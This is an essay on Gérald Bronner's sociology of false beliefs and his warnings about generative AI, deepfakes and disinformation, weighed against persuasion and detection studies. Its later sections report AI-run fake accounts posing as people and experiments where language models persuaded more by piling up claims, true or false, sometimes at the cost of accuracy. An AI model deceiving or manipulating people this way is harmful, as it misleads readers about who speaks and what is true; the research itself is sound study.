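# Gérald Bronner on generative AI, deepfakes and the future of disinformation

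## Bronner's theory of why false beliefs spread

Gérald Bronner, born in Nancy in 1969, is a French sociologist who studies how people come to hold collective beliefs, why they keep them, and why some false ones spread so successfully. He has been a professor at the Sorbonne since 2022, belongs to the Académie des technologies and the Académie nationale de médecine, and has chaired a state commission on the digital age. Walzer (2022), in *Le retour « rationaliste » de la sociologie des croyances collectives*, reports from interviews that Bronner grew up poor, in a home with two books, the Bible and one about extraterrestrials, and as a teenager believed in the end of the world. At university he read Raymond Boudon (1934–2013), a sociologist who explained beliefs by reconstructing people's reasons for them, and learned from him that one can believe crazy things without being crazy. Bronner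 combined Boudon's approach with the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive others, while misinformation is spread without that intent. Much of what Bronner studies is misinformation, since his believers are mostly sincere. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he turned to generative AI and deepfakes. Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound or video on request, and they include large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that they appear to show something real. His 2025 book *À l'assaut du réel* belongs to this later period, but he had already set out his theory of why false beliefs spread in *La Démocratie des crédules* ("the democracy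 of the gullible", 2013) and *Apocalypse cognitive* (2021).

### An open market for belief

In the earlier book, Bronner (2013) assumes that people have reasons for their beliefs, though having reasons does not make them right. He does not attribute belief in conspiracy theories to stupidity or dishonesty. A conspiracy theory can appeal to rational people because it ties scattered facts together, gives the pleasure of solving a riddle, is easy to remember, and makes them feel less naive than others.

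People have always had such reasons, so Bronner looks for what has changed in how ideas circulate. Ideas, beliefs and information compete for people's attention and assent in what he calls the cognitive market. Before the internet, gatekeepers such as journalists, academics and union representatives largely decided what entered it. As Bronner (2021) observes in *Apocalypse cognitive*, anyone with a social media account can now contradict a professor of medicine about vaccines, possibly in front of a larger audience. He calls this the deregulation of the cognitive market. He is uncomfortable condemning it because it follows from liberty and equality, and he blames nobody in particular for the results, not even conspiracy theorists.

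One result is that fringe ideas spread. Bronner (2021) said in *La révolution numérique met-elle en péril notre civilisation ?*, a talk he gave that June at the Institut Diderot, a French think tank, that arguments against vaccines are as old as vaccines but long stayed inside small radical groups. In a short article for the chemistry journal L'Actualité chimique (2018), he wrote that over 40 percent of French people said they distrusted vaccines, up from 10 percent in the early 2000s. The rise fits his account, but the two figures alone cannot separate the internet's effect from other causes, such as the quarrel over France's 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign.

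The other result is a huge volume of information. By Bronner's figures, humanity produced 150 exabytes of data in 2005 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and eight times as much in 2010. Nobody can attend to more than a tiny fraction of that, so people choose. Bronner borrows from the communication researchers Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson the idea that people tend to settle on the proposition that gives them the largest mental effect for the least effort. As the amount of information grows, it becomes easier to find an account of the world that is convenient rather than true.

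Publishers who depend on attention supply whatever information people are already inclined to click on, an outcome Bronner calls cognitive demagogy. Newsrooms racing their competitors also have less time for checking. Bronner doesn't think journalists are worse than anyone else, and wrote in 2013 that any profession under the same constraints would drift the same way. He objects to excessive competition rather than to competition as such. A chapter of the English edition, *Belief and Misbelief Asymmetry on the Internet*, is titled "Competition Serves the Truth, Excessive Competition Harms It".

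### How a search confirms a belief

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept information that supports what one already believes, is the most important bias in the theory. Bronner (2012), in *Les croyances à l’heure d’Internet*, illustrates it with a scare in Seattle in the 1950s. People heard that windscreens in the city were mysteriously pitted, checked their own, and found pits. Some blamed Soviet nuclear tests, others acid thrown up from new road surfaces. Investigators then established that windscreens elsewhere were just as pitted. The pits were ordinary wear that drivers had never looked at closely before. Checking cars in a neighbouring town would have disproved the rumour, but that took more effort, and people do not ordinarily test an idea they find plausible in this way.

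Someone who suspects that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 can type "CIA" and "9/11" into a search engine and quickly find hundreds of supporting pages. Reading five of them feels like research and strengthens the suspicion. To test the belief, the same person would have to run a different search, such as one for the engineers' explanation of why the towers fell, and read the results just as patiently. Bronner argues that people have long looked for support for what they already suspect, and that the web has made this easier.

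From this he derives what he calls, in Aspenia Online's *The information market*, the "theorem of information credulity": the more unselected information a society contains, the more credulity will spread. "Theorem" overstates the claim, which holds only if everything else stays the same, a condition his 2012 paper does include. More unselected information also makes more refutations available, and only evidence can show whether people see them. His evidence is a 2006 survey in which 94 percent of 2,300 readers of political blogs said they read only blogs that matched their own outlook, but people who read political blogs in 2006 were probably more partisan than most.

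### Why believers out-argue everyone else

For someone with no opinion, the difficulty lies instead in what information is available to find. In July and August 2010, Bronner searched Google in French for four neutral terms and sorted the first thirty relevant results for each. He stopped at thirty because surveys indicated that at least 95 percent of users never went further.

| Topic | For the belief | Against it | Neutral | Off topic |
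|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychokinesis | 17 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Loch Ness monster | 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Crop circles as alien signs | 14 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Astrology | 28 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 86 sites that took a side, 73 backed the belief, or about 85 percent. But they made up only 61 percent of all 120 results, and slightly under half of the results for crop circles. Bronner states that the exercise measured what Google offered that summer and did not directly measure what people believed.

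Bronner thinks money partly explains the astrology result, but there is little money to be made from psychokinesis. His explanation is that believers are more motivated than non-believers. A belief is part of the believer's identity, so believers look for material that strengthens it and enjoy sharing what they find. Non-believers are mostly indifferent. An astronomer could easily explain what is wrong with astrology, but would gain nothing professionally by doing so and has other work to do. Bronner compares this to the economist Mancur Olson's observation that when many people would benefit from a common effort, each is tempted to leave the work to the others, and small, determined groups get their way. Declared rationalist associations, the only sceptics with a cause of their own, produced 54 percent of the sceptical viewpoints in his sample.

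The same imbalance appeared in online forums. In the 14 on-topic forums, Bronner counted 211 viewpoints, of which 83 defended the belief, 45 attacked it and 83 were neutral. Believers backed 36 percent of their posts with a document, a link or a developed argument. Sceptics did so in 10 percent of theirs and often just made jokes. He later described the internet as an odd democracy in which some people vote a thousand times and others never. In an interview with Markert (2023), he said that 1 percent of social media accounts produce 33 percent of the available information. The interview was published a month after ChatGPT's release but was not about AI.

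It is less certain how far this applies beyond the Loch Ness monster. Bronner picked subjects on which scientific opinion is settled and few scientists have reason to write. He concedes that non-believers mobilise well when a question is in lively public dispute, which would seem to include much of politics. But in the lively dispute over vaccines, he still finds opponents of vaccination more active than its defenders.

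Motivated people also accumulate arguments. Bronner calls the result an "argumentative millefeuille", his best-known coinage, after the layered pastry. It is a pile of individually weak arguments that makes a fragile theory look solid. (Some English pages call it an "argumentative yarrow", because millefeuille is also a French name for that plant.) On the day of the January 2015 attack on the satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo*, he counted 25 arguments for a conspiracy in circulation. Four days later there were more than 100, some ridiculous and others unsettling. Someone who refuted three would still have had more than ninety left, and answering them all would have required expertise in ballistics, geopolitics and several other fields.

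The layers of argument need not fit together. Bronner and Cordonier (2018), in *Credulity and the cognitive market*, found that they often support no coherent alternative theory and simply instil doubt about the official one. That would explain how the same person can suspect both the British monarchy and a foreign secret service of killing Princess Diana. In Bronner's reading, such people are saying that they wouldn't be surprised if something like that were true.

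### Is false news six times as viral?

Boudon held that, under free competition, the ideas that win in the long run are those whose reasons many different people can endorse, and that societies then rarely go back on them. His usual example was the abolition of the death penalty. Bronner disagrees with his teacher. He argues that competition favours the most satisfying product, and that the most satisfying idea is often not the best one. Biases are also widely shared, so many people can converge on the same mistake.

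As proof, Bronner told the Institut Diderot audience that false information is six times as viral as true information. He cited a study of some 136,000 Twitter stories, which he said *Science* had published in May 2018. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) actually came out in March and covers about 126,000 stories. Those errors are minor, but the multiplier is a more serious problem.

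Vosoughi and colleagues studied stories that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The fact-checkers' verdicts agreed 95 to 98 percent of the time. About 3 million people had tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. The researchers traced the cascades, the chains of retweets that start from a single post, and found that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones, with the largest gap in politics. The top 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

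The figure of six measures speed, since true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. One headline announcing the work of Vosoughi and colleagues read that fake news "travels six times faster". Virality more naturally means how readily people pass something on, and by that measure the gap was much smaller, with false stories 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The study therefore supports the direction of Bronner's claim but not its size. It also covers only one platform and only stories that someone thought worth fact-checking, which leaves out most of the news. Bronner told the same audience that the information circulating most, even online, still comes from conventional media.

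### Brain time and what Bronner expected of AI

*Apocalypse cognitive* keeps this account of the market and adds that everyone on it competes for what Bronner calls available brain time, the part of the day left after work, household tasks and biological needs such as sleep. He estimates that France's total has grown roughly eightfold since the early nineteenth century, thanks to higher productivity, labour law and longer lives. The total also reflects population growth, so it does not mean that each French person has eight times the leisure of an ancestor in 1800. Michelot (2021), reviewing the book for an education journal, doubts the book's premise that humans have more free time than ever, citing the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's case for Stone Age abundance. Michelot also finds the book hasty in its use of research.

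Bronner regards this time as humanity's most precious treasure and asks how people use it. They spend a good part of it on screens, and for him, what they watch there reveals human nature, an "apocalypse" in the original Greek sense of revelation. He explains what draws their attention with the cocktail party effect, in which a guest following one conversation at a noisy party still hears his own name from across the room. Bronner argues that sex, fear, conflict and anything that concerns oneself attract attention in the same way on a crowded information market. One of his examples from search data is Manuel Valls, who was prime minister during the terrorist attacks of 2015, but whose name was searched most when a man slapped him during a primary campaign.

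Bronner suggests that people have a taste for fear because the ancestors who ran from every rustle in the bushes outlived the calm ones, an evolutionary explanation he himself describes as fairly speculative. In *Le biais Bronner ou la reductio ad cerebrum*, the sociologist Boullier (2021) mocks the whole approach for explaining everything by "the brain". Search peaks show only what caught people's attention, not whether they believed it. The link between fear and false belief is a further inference, though a reasonable one, since someone who invents a story can make it as frightening as he likes and a reporter can't.

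In *L'apocalypse, c'est maintenant ?*, a review of the book, Masingue (2021) reports Bronner's argument that industrial machines had relieved people of physical work and that AI would free still more brain time by taking over some mental tasks, a process he calls externalisation. Bronner worried about how audiences would use that time, a concern he also raises in his foreword. His explanation of the supply of false beliefs, as he had developed it by then, rested on human effort. Believers prevailed because they would spend evenings writing posts and finding links to build up their case, while other people had things they would rather do.

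## What Bronner says generative AI changes

Judging from the theory in his older books, Bronner has an obvious reason to worry about generative AI, because it can do the work of his motivated believers for anybody, with almost no effort or expense. His own remarks about AI are brief and scattered. They concern the volume of content, the imitation of people, the loss of visual proof, and the public's appetite for fictions.

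### Warnings from before ChatGPT

In September 2021 President Emmanuel Macron asked Bronner to chair a hundred-day commission on how digital technology disturbs democratic life. Its report, *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique*, came out in January 2022, more than ten months before ChatGPT. In it, the commission warned that states, criminals and ordinary individuals could all cheaply make content go viral by artificial means, hide their identity, and fabricate images or videos almost impossible to tell from real ones. The report is a collective text, so the warning is Bronner's only in that he chaired the group and presented its findings.

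The commission also described two ways in which the volume of messages can persuade. First, people are more inclined to believe a claim they have met before, and a single earlier encounter can be enough. They also tend to remember the message and forget the source. Second, people take account of what others think, especially on technical subjects where they have no view of their own, and on social media they judge what others think by the posts they happen to see. The commission called this social calibration. Anyone who can pose as many people online can exploit both tendencies. The commission had human activists and foreign services in mind, so applying its reasoning to language models is a small further step.

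The commission wrote that false content is probably a minority of the news people see online, but that a small dose can still matter. It cited an experiment from September 2020 in which researchers showed five misleading posts about Covid vaccines to 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States. Afterwards, the share who firmly intended to get vaccinated was about six percentage points lower than among people who had seen accurate posts. The experiment measured stated intentions, and the commission vouched for the effect only in the short term.

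Bronner took these findings to the culture and education committee of the French lower house on 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Gérald Bronner* (2022), he cited a survey by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which put the rate of false information at close to 20 percent on social networks that young people use for news. He told the deputies that a world with 50 percent false information would be unlivable. He gave no reason for choosing 50 percent, and it is best taken as a figure of speech. But it does show that he fears a rise in the proportion of false information, to the point where it would no longer be sensible to trust what one reads by default.

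He also told the deputies about what he called inauthentic diversity. Democracies should protect minority opinions, he said, but he wondered whether people can judge freely when most of what they see comes from a small minority. He was talking about real people who post a great deal. Fake accounts make the distortion worse, since there may be nobody who holds the opinions they post.

### The appetite for fictions

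Bronner's theory had always included a demand for false beliefs. In *À l'assaut du réel* ("the assault on reality"), published on 27 August 2025, Bronner (2025) argues that people also increasingly want reality itself to change to suit them. His publisher, Presses universitaires de France (2025), presented the book as an account of the move from post-truth, in which false information spreads so widely that people lose track of the facts, to post-reality, in which they expect reality to yield to their desires. Bronner attributes this wish to a permanent human trait that makes us "magician monkeys". He thinks the new development is a general deregulation of desire, which has lost its old restraints much as information did on the cognitive market.

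Bronner explained the steps of this argument in *Are modern uncertainties fragmenting our shared sense of reality?*, a Polytechnique Insights interview of 13 January 2026. People used to place their hopes in a shared future, he says, but faith in progress has faded. As evidence he points to Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often words occur in books and shows "progress" declining since the 1960s. He also cites an Ipsos survey in 50 countries, in which 62 percent agreed that only the present matters and the future can take care of itself. When people no longer look to the future, they turn to themselves and ask who they could have become. This frustrates them, because they usually imagine someone better. Bronner says they can then easily come to demand that others accept their feelings as a standard of truth.

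The last step of the argument is the weakest. A word can go out of fashion for many reasons, and someone who tells a pollster that only the present matters may just be worried about paying the rent. Neither finding shows that people expect facts to yield to their wishes. Bronner's evidence for that comes from the communities he describes in the book. "Shifters", mostly girls, practise a mental exercise similar to lucid dreaming and say that it takes them to other universes. Therians identify as wholly or partly non-human, and fictosexuals feel desire only for fictional characters. Hikikomori, who first appeared in Japan in the 1980s and are mostly young men, stop leaving their bedrooms. Bronner doesn't expect everyone to end up like this. He calls such groups the "grimace" of the era as opposed to its face, and studies them because he thinks extreme cases reveal a milder and more common tendency.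 Even so, hikikomori and shifters may have less in common than his theory requires.

AI did not start these trends, since the decline of "progress" began some sixty years before ChatGPT and the hikikomori appeared about forty years before it. The book's summary likewise lists AI and virtual reality among the developments that heighten the deregulation of desire, not as its origin. In the January interview, Bronner mentions AI only once, in passing, as a technology that disrupts how people see themselves and the world.

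In a review titled *Nouvelles manières d'accommoder le réel*, the philosopher Roger-Pol Droit quotes Bronner's observation that in the digital world "robots talk to robots", a development that could one day lead to "a terminal stage" in the corruption of reality. Droit also cites an example from the book, in which ChatGPT wrote impeccably constructed scientific reports on the benefits of drugs that do not exist.

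The fake drug reports are the more concrete of the two, and they fit what Bronner told the deputies in 2022, that most of what people claim to know rests on trust in others, including communities of experts. A reader who cannot repeat a clinical trial looks for signs of seriousness, such as a methods section, a table of results and a list of references. Producing those signs used to take training and time. If a chatbot can supply them in a minute, the reader can no longer learn much from them, and someone building an argumentative millefeuille can add a layer that looks like science. This reasoning extends Bronner's example, but it is probably the best argument that AI matters to his theory, because it does not depend on anyone's wish to escape reality.

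The line about robots is harder to assess. It might refer to automated accounts replying to one another, or to systems that summarise text other systems wrote. In either case, people would gradually drop out of the exchange, and it would lose the ordinary checks that come from having looked at the thing under discussion. Bronner presents this as a possible outcome, and Droit reports it in the conditional.

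Artificial companions would suit the demand Bronner describes even better than fake reports do, because someone who desires a fictional character can now talk with one that is as agreeable as they like. This is also an inference from his argument.

How much AI adds depends on whether weak demand or limited supply was holding fictions back. *IA générative & mésinformation* (Curien, Biernat and colleagues, 2025), a report approved in December 2024 by the Académie des technologies, to which Bronner belongs, considers the supply side. It suggests that generative AI could set off a latent demand for fakes by raising their quality, with a snowball effect, but adds that it is too early to know. Bronner neither wrote the report nor sat on its working group, and his emphasis is different, because in his account the demand is already active. The difficulty for him is that the stronger this demand is,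 the less difference better fakes should make. People who badly want a fiction will often settle for a crude one, and shifters need no software at all.

### The talk at the Collège de France

Bronner gave his fullest public statement on AI on 15 October 2025, in a talk titled "Are we destroying reality?" at the Collège de France in Paris. The organisers' announcement, the Louis Bachelier Institute's *Conversations Coming soon* (2025), described the talk as an extension of his earlier books that would address the role of AI and virtual reality in the "deregulation of reality". Their report of the evening, the Louis Bachelier Institute's *Back to Future Conversations* (2025), summarises the talk with quotations and contains only a few lines on AI.

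Bronner's first point there was that the boundaries between reality and artificially produced images or videos are becoming "more and more porous". This matters because recordings have long been a way to settle arguments. People who distrusted each other's newspapers could still watch the same footage, and faking it was difficult enough that most people did not have to consider the possibility. Once faking is easy, viewers can believe a deepfake or dismiss a genuine video as one. The second mistake helps liars, because a politician caught on camera can say that a machine made the recording. Other writers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Bronner's word "porous" covers both mistakes, although he does not spell them out in the quoted remark.

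He then turned to astroturfing, the use of fake or coordinated accounts to make an opinion look like a spontaneous popular movement. Behind these accounts, he said, there are "fewer and fewer human actors" and more and more artificial intelligences. Unlike a fake image, such an account can deceive people even if everything it posts is true, because it misleads them about who is speaking. Organisers once had to hire people to run the accounts or send out the same message many times, which made the accounts easier to spot. A language model can give each account its own vocabulary and grievances, and reply to whoever answers. In Bronner's terms, it can fake the evidence that people use for social calibration.

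The remark needs figures to support it as a description of the present, and the Institute reports none. To show that humans are disappearing from astroturfing, researchers would have to identify a good sample of fake accounts, establish which ones are run by machines, and repeat the exercise over time. Bronner's claim about the effect of these manipulations is more modest. He said that they add "fuel to the fire" and so help to polarise democratic societies, which assumes that these societies were already polarised to some degree.

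Bronner told the audience that people risk living in the same society "but not quite in the same world", which is the consequence he fears most. He argued that no human problem can be solved without agreement on the facts. That is too strong, because people often compromise on a policy while disagreeing about why it is needed. His argument is more convincing for problems such as climate change or a pandemic, where those who deny the problem have no reason to compromise.

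Bronner was using almost the same sentence before generative AI reached the public. In January 2022 his commission applied it to some citizens of the United States, citing Kellyanne Conway, the adviser to Donald Trump who defended a false claim about the size of his inauguration crowd as an "alternative fact". That November he told the deputies that France faced the same threat, citing the endless debates of the pandemic. He has since added AI to a list of causes that already included social media and hyperactive minorities, and some of the problem is older than both. The commission cited Stanford research which found that hostility towards other political parties had been rising in France for forty years, much of that time before social media.

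To show that the concern is widely shared, Bronner cited a World Economic Forum report that ranks misinformation as the leading short-term global risk, ahead of extreme weather. The ranking comes from a survey of what worries respondents, who see the same alarming news coverage as everyone else. It does not measure how much damage misinformation does, let alone how much of that damage comes from AI.

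### One percent of accounts, a third of the posts

Bronner also told the Collège de France audience that 1 percent of social media accounts produce 33 percent of visible content, often the most polarised. He said these "superbroadcasters" are generally radical. He has used the figure for years, but its wording has changed. At the 2022 hearing, he said that 1 percent of users *publish* 33 percent of content. Soon afterwards he told Markert that they produce a third of the *available information*. By 2025 he was describing it as a third of *visible* content.

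These quantities differ because an account can publish thousands of posts that hardly anybody sees, while a celebrity who posts once a week reaches millions. Bronner's argument depends on visibility, because people adjust their opinions to what they see, but the 2022 wording only supports a claim about output. The figure's origin is also unclear. Bronner credited it to unnamed "recent studies" at the hearing, while the Louis Bachelier Institute attributes it to his own work. Neither description specifies the platform or period it covers. Since he was already using the number before ChatGPT came out, it cannot measure any effect of ChatGPT.

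An example with invented numbers can help show why automated accounts would worry Bronner. Suppose 10,000 accounts publish 100,000 posts in a month, and the busiest 100 publish 33 percent of them. Those 100 accounts make 330 posts each, while the other 9,900 make about 7 each. Someone then adds 100 automated accounts that are as active as the busiest humans.

| Accounts | Posts each | Total posts | Share before | Share after |
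|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 busiest humans | 330 | 33,000 | 33% | 25% |
| 9,900 other humans | about 7 | 67,000 | 67% | 50% |
| 100 automated accounts | 330 | 33,000 | none | 25% |

The loud accounts' share of posts rises from a third to about half, although they still make up only 2 percent of all accounts. Ordinary users still write 67,000 posts, but these now compete with 66,000 from the loud accounts. If a post takes two minutes to write, people would have needed 1,100 hours to produce what the automated accounts added. A language model removes most of the labour that had kept Bronner's motivated minorities small.

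The result changes a good deal when we count views. Suppose each human post gets the same number of views and each automated post gets a tenth as many, because new accounts have few followers. The automated accounts then receive about 3 percent of all views, and the loud accounts' combined share rises only from 33 to 35 percent. Whether AI can flood a debate therefore depends heavily on how platforms distribute posts and on whether fake accounts can attract real followers. Better imitation might help them attract followers, which is why Bronner's claim about volume depends on his claim about imitation.

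### Kinder words for machines

Bronner has seen benefits in some new technologies. In 2021 he expected AI to free up people's time, and at the 2022 hearing he called some of the promises of virtual reality wonderful, citing teaching, the fight against stereotypes and the treatment of phobias such as vertigo. He declined to predict how the metaverse, the shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting, would develop, and told the deputies that it might not work at all. That caution contrasts with the "terminal stage" of his 2025 book.

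Others around Bronner have argued more directly that AI can help against falsehood. At the round table after his Collège de France talk, Élise Hermant, head of communications at the bank BNP Paribas, said that the major language models still give weight to official sources. If she is right, someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines may get an answer closer to the medical consensus than the one that the motivated minorities Bronner describes would have given them through a search engine. Curien and colleagues describe what they call curative AI, which can look for coordinated fake accounts, detect synthetic images, sound and text, and assist journalists and fact-checkers. They also report that shortages of money and suitable data are slowing the training of detection models, and that Europe's public funding for such tools is tiny compared with what the big AI companies spend on their own research.

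## What the evidence says about his fears

Bronner worries that AI will add more falsehood to an information market that already has too much. Simon, Altay and Mercier challenged similar fears in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published within a year of ChatGPT's release. They were responding to journalists and AI researchers rather than Bronner, but if they are right, much of his worry about the volume of falsehood is unfounded.

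### Is falsehood in short supply?

Simon and colleagues argue that demand, more than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Cheaper production would matter if false stories were scarce, or if many people wanted false stories they could not find, but they see no evidence of either. Misinformation is plentiful and rarely sits behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it. Its members have the same access as everyone else, but they have low trust in institutions or are strongly partisan. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in the more corrupt ones. People's attention is also limited, so most of what AI adds will go unseen. Propagandists still have to pay to reach an audience, and a language model does little to lower that cost.

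Reliable news is also far more common than misleading content. They estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for it to overtake reliable content. That multiplier depends on how much of what people see is already false. If the share is 5 percent, the audience for false content must grow 19-fold relative to that for true news to reach the 50 percent that Bronner called unlivable in 2022. If the share is already 20 percent, the figure he gave that day for the social networks young people use, a fourfold rise is enough. Harm could begin well before the share reaches 50 percent.

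Bronner could accept much of the argument, since demand is also central to his theory and he agrees that conventional media still supply most of what circulates. He disagrees with Simon and colleagues about who wants falsehood. They think the demand comes from a minority who were already distrustful or partisan, so new supply mostly serves existing believers. Bronner thinks that shared biases leave everyone open to a satisfying error and that motivated believers can win over people with no opinion, so new supply can create believers.

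In the vaccine experiment that Bronner's commission cited, misleading posts swayed ordinary people, which supports him on one point. But the researchers showed them the posts, and Simon and colleagues would reply that most people would never have come across the posts otherwise.

In *Don't panic yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) later compared the forecasts with the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They concluded that the predicted effects of generative AI did not happen, and that politicians' readiness to lie mattered much more. Mass persuasion is hard whatever the method. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the campaign had little effect on them.

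They also question the commission's assumption that people come to believe claims they encounter often. In psychology experiments, repetition does increase belief. But when people repeatedly encountered false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less, and the effect disappears if people don't trust the source. If so, a thousand fake accounts repeating a claim would do little to persuade readers, unless readers thought the accounts belonged to people like them.

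Elections are a demanding test, though, because people's beliefs can change without changing their votes. Simon and Altay themselves report that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people intend to vote. A campaign that won no votes may therefore still have misled people, and Bronner is mainly concerned with what people believe.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. In 2023 Simon and colleagues set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". Researchers have since measured how well AI argues.

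Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people.

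In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger human opponents. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points participants' agreement shifted, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

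| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion, and the correlation was about as strong for false claims as for true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how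 much of what the partner said was false.

This is close to Bronner's argumentative millefeuille, which persuades by the number of arguments it contains. Hackenburg and colleagues did not set out to test his idea, and they counted claims without rating how weak each one was. They also leave open why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Any of these would also explain why a millefeuille persuades.

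Hackenburg and other colleagues had already tested 19 models on 76,977 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive, such as special training or an instruction to pack in information, also tended to make them less accurate. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little persuasiveness, which is in tension with Salvi and colleagues' result. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, which suggests that developers have some control over how much accuracy is lost.

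Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to keep people talking to the AI, and few will talk to a stranger for 14 minutes unless someone pays them, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Reaching an audience is therefore still a problem, though a much smaller one for chatbots that people consult by choice, as hundreds of millions do every week. With those chatbots, the companies that train the models are better placed to influence opinion than anyone running fake accounts, a case that Bronner's remarks about astroturfing do not cover.

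### A chatbot against conspiracy theories

The same abilities can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

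In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin and colleagues, a team that included all three, again found a reduction in conspiracy beliefs, this time with 955 participants. The effect did not differ significantly between people who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to a human expert.

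Whether this counts against Bronner depends on what he thinks bias does. His Seattle drivers kept a false idea because testing it took effort, and his sceptics lacked the expertise to answer every layer of a millefeuille. A chatbot removes both obstacles by bringing believers contrary evidence and answering one argument after another for as long as they like. To that extent, the experiment supports his diagnosis and gives him a reason to be less pessimistic. But he also holds that a belief becomes part of the believer's identity, which is harder to reconcile with people weakening their beliefs after a short chat with a machine. The result fits best with Boudon's lesson that believers have reasons, since reasons can then also change their minds.

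The effect is modest, however. Someone who starts at 80 on a 100-point scale and loses a fifth ends at 64 and is still a believer. The researchers also recruited people to have the conversation, whereas much of the effect of confirmation bias comes earlier, when it keeps people from looking for one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI did the opposite and talked people into conspiracy beliefs.

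### Deceived or merely unsure

Laboratory evidence largely supports Bronner's claim that the boundary between real and artificial images is growing porous. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants, who correctly told real from fake about 55.5 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time.

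People may be influenced by a video even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most of those who saw a warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that participants used the video because they thought the task required it.

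These tests show people a recording without its context. Elsewhere, viewers can also consider who posted it and whether anyone they trust has confirmed it, though they don't always trust the right sources. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2025), students defended a false story to the deputy Laetitia Saint-Paul by saying they had seen it on TikTok, which made her realise that foreign powers could use AI to interfere in France. Simon and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that fact-checkers struggled less with deepfakes than with crude tricks such as cropping a picture or taking it out of context. Those tricks still work, although fakes have become much easier to make since then.

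Distrust of true news could do more damage than belief in false news. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of how more than 194,000 people in 40 countries judged news stories. On average, people were good at spotting false news, and they more often erred by distrusting true news than by believing false news. If, hypothetically, 50 of every 1,000 stories were false and alarm about deepfakes made people 5 percentage points more likely to reject any story, they would reject two or three more false stories and 47 or 48 more true ones.

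Politicians who want to deny real evidence might benefit from that distrust. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's scandal, and some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it largely failed when they had seen it on video.

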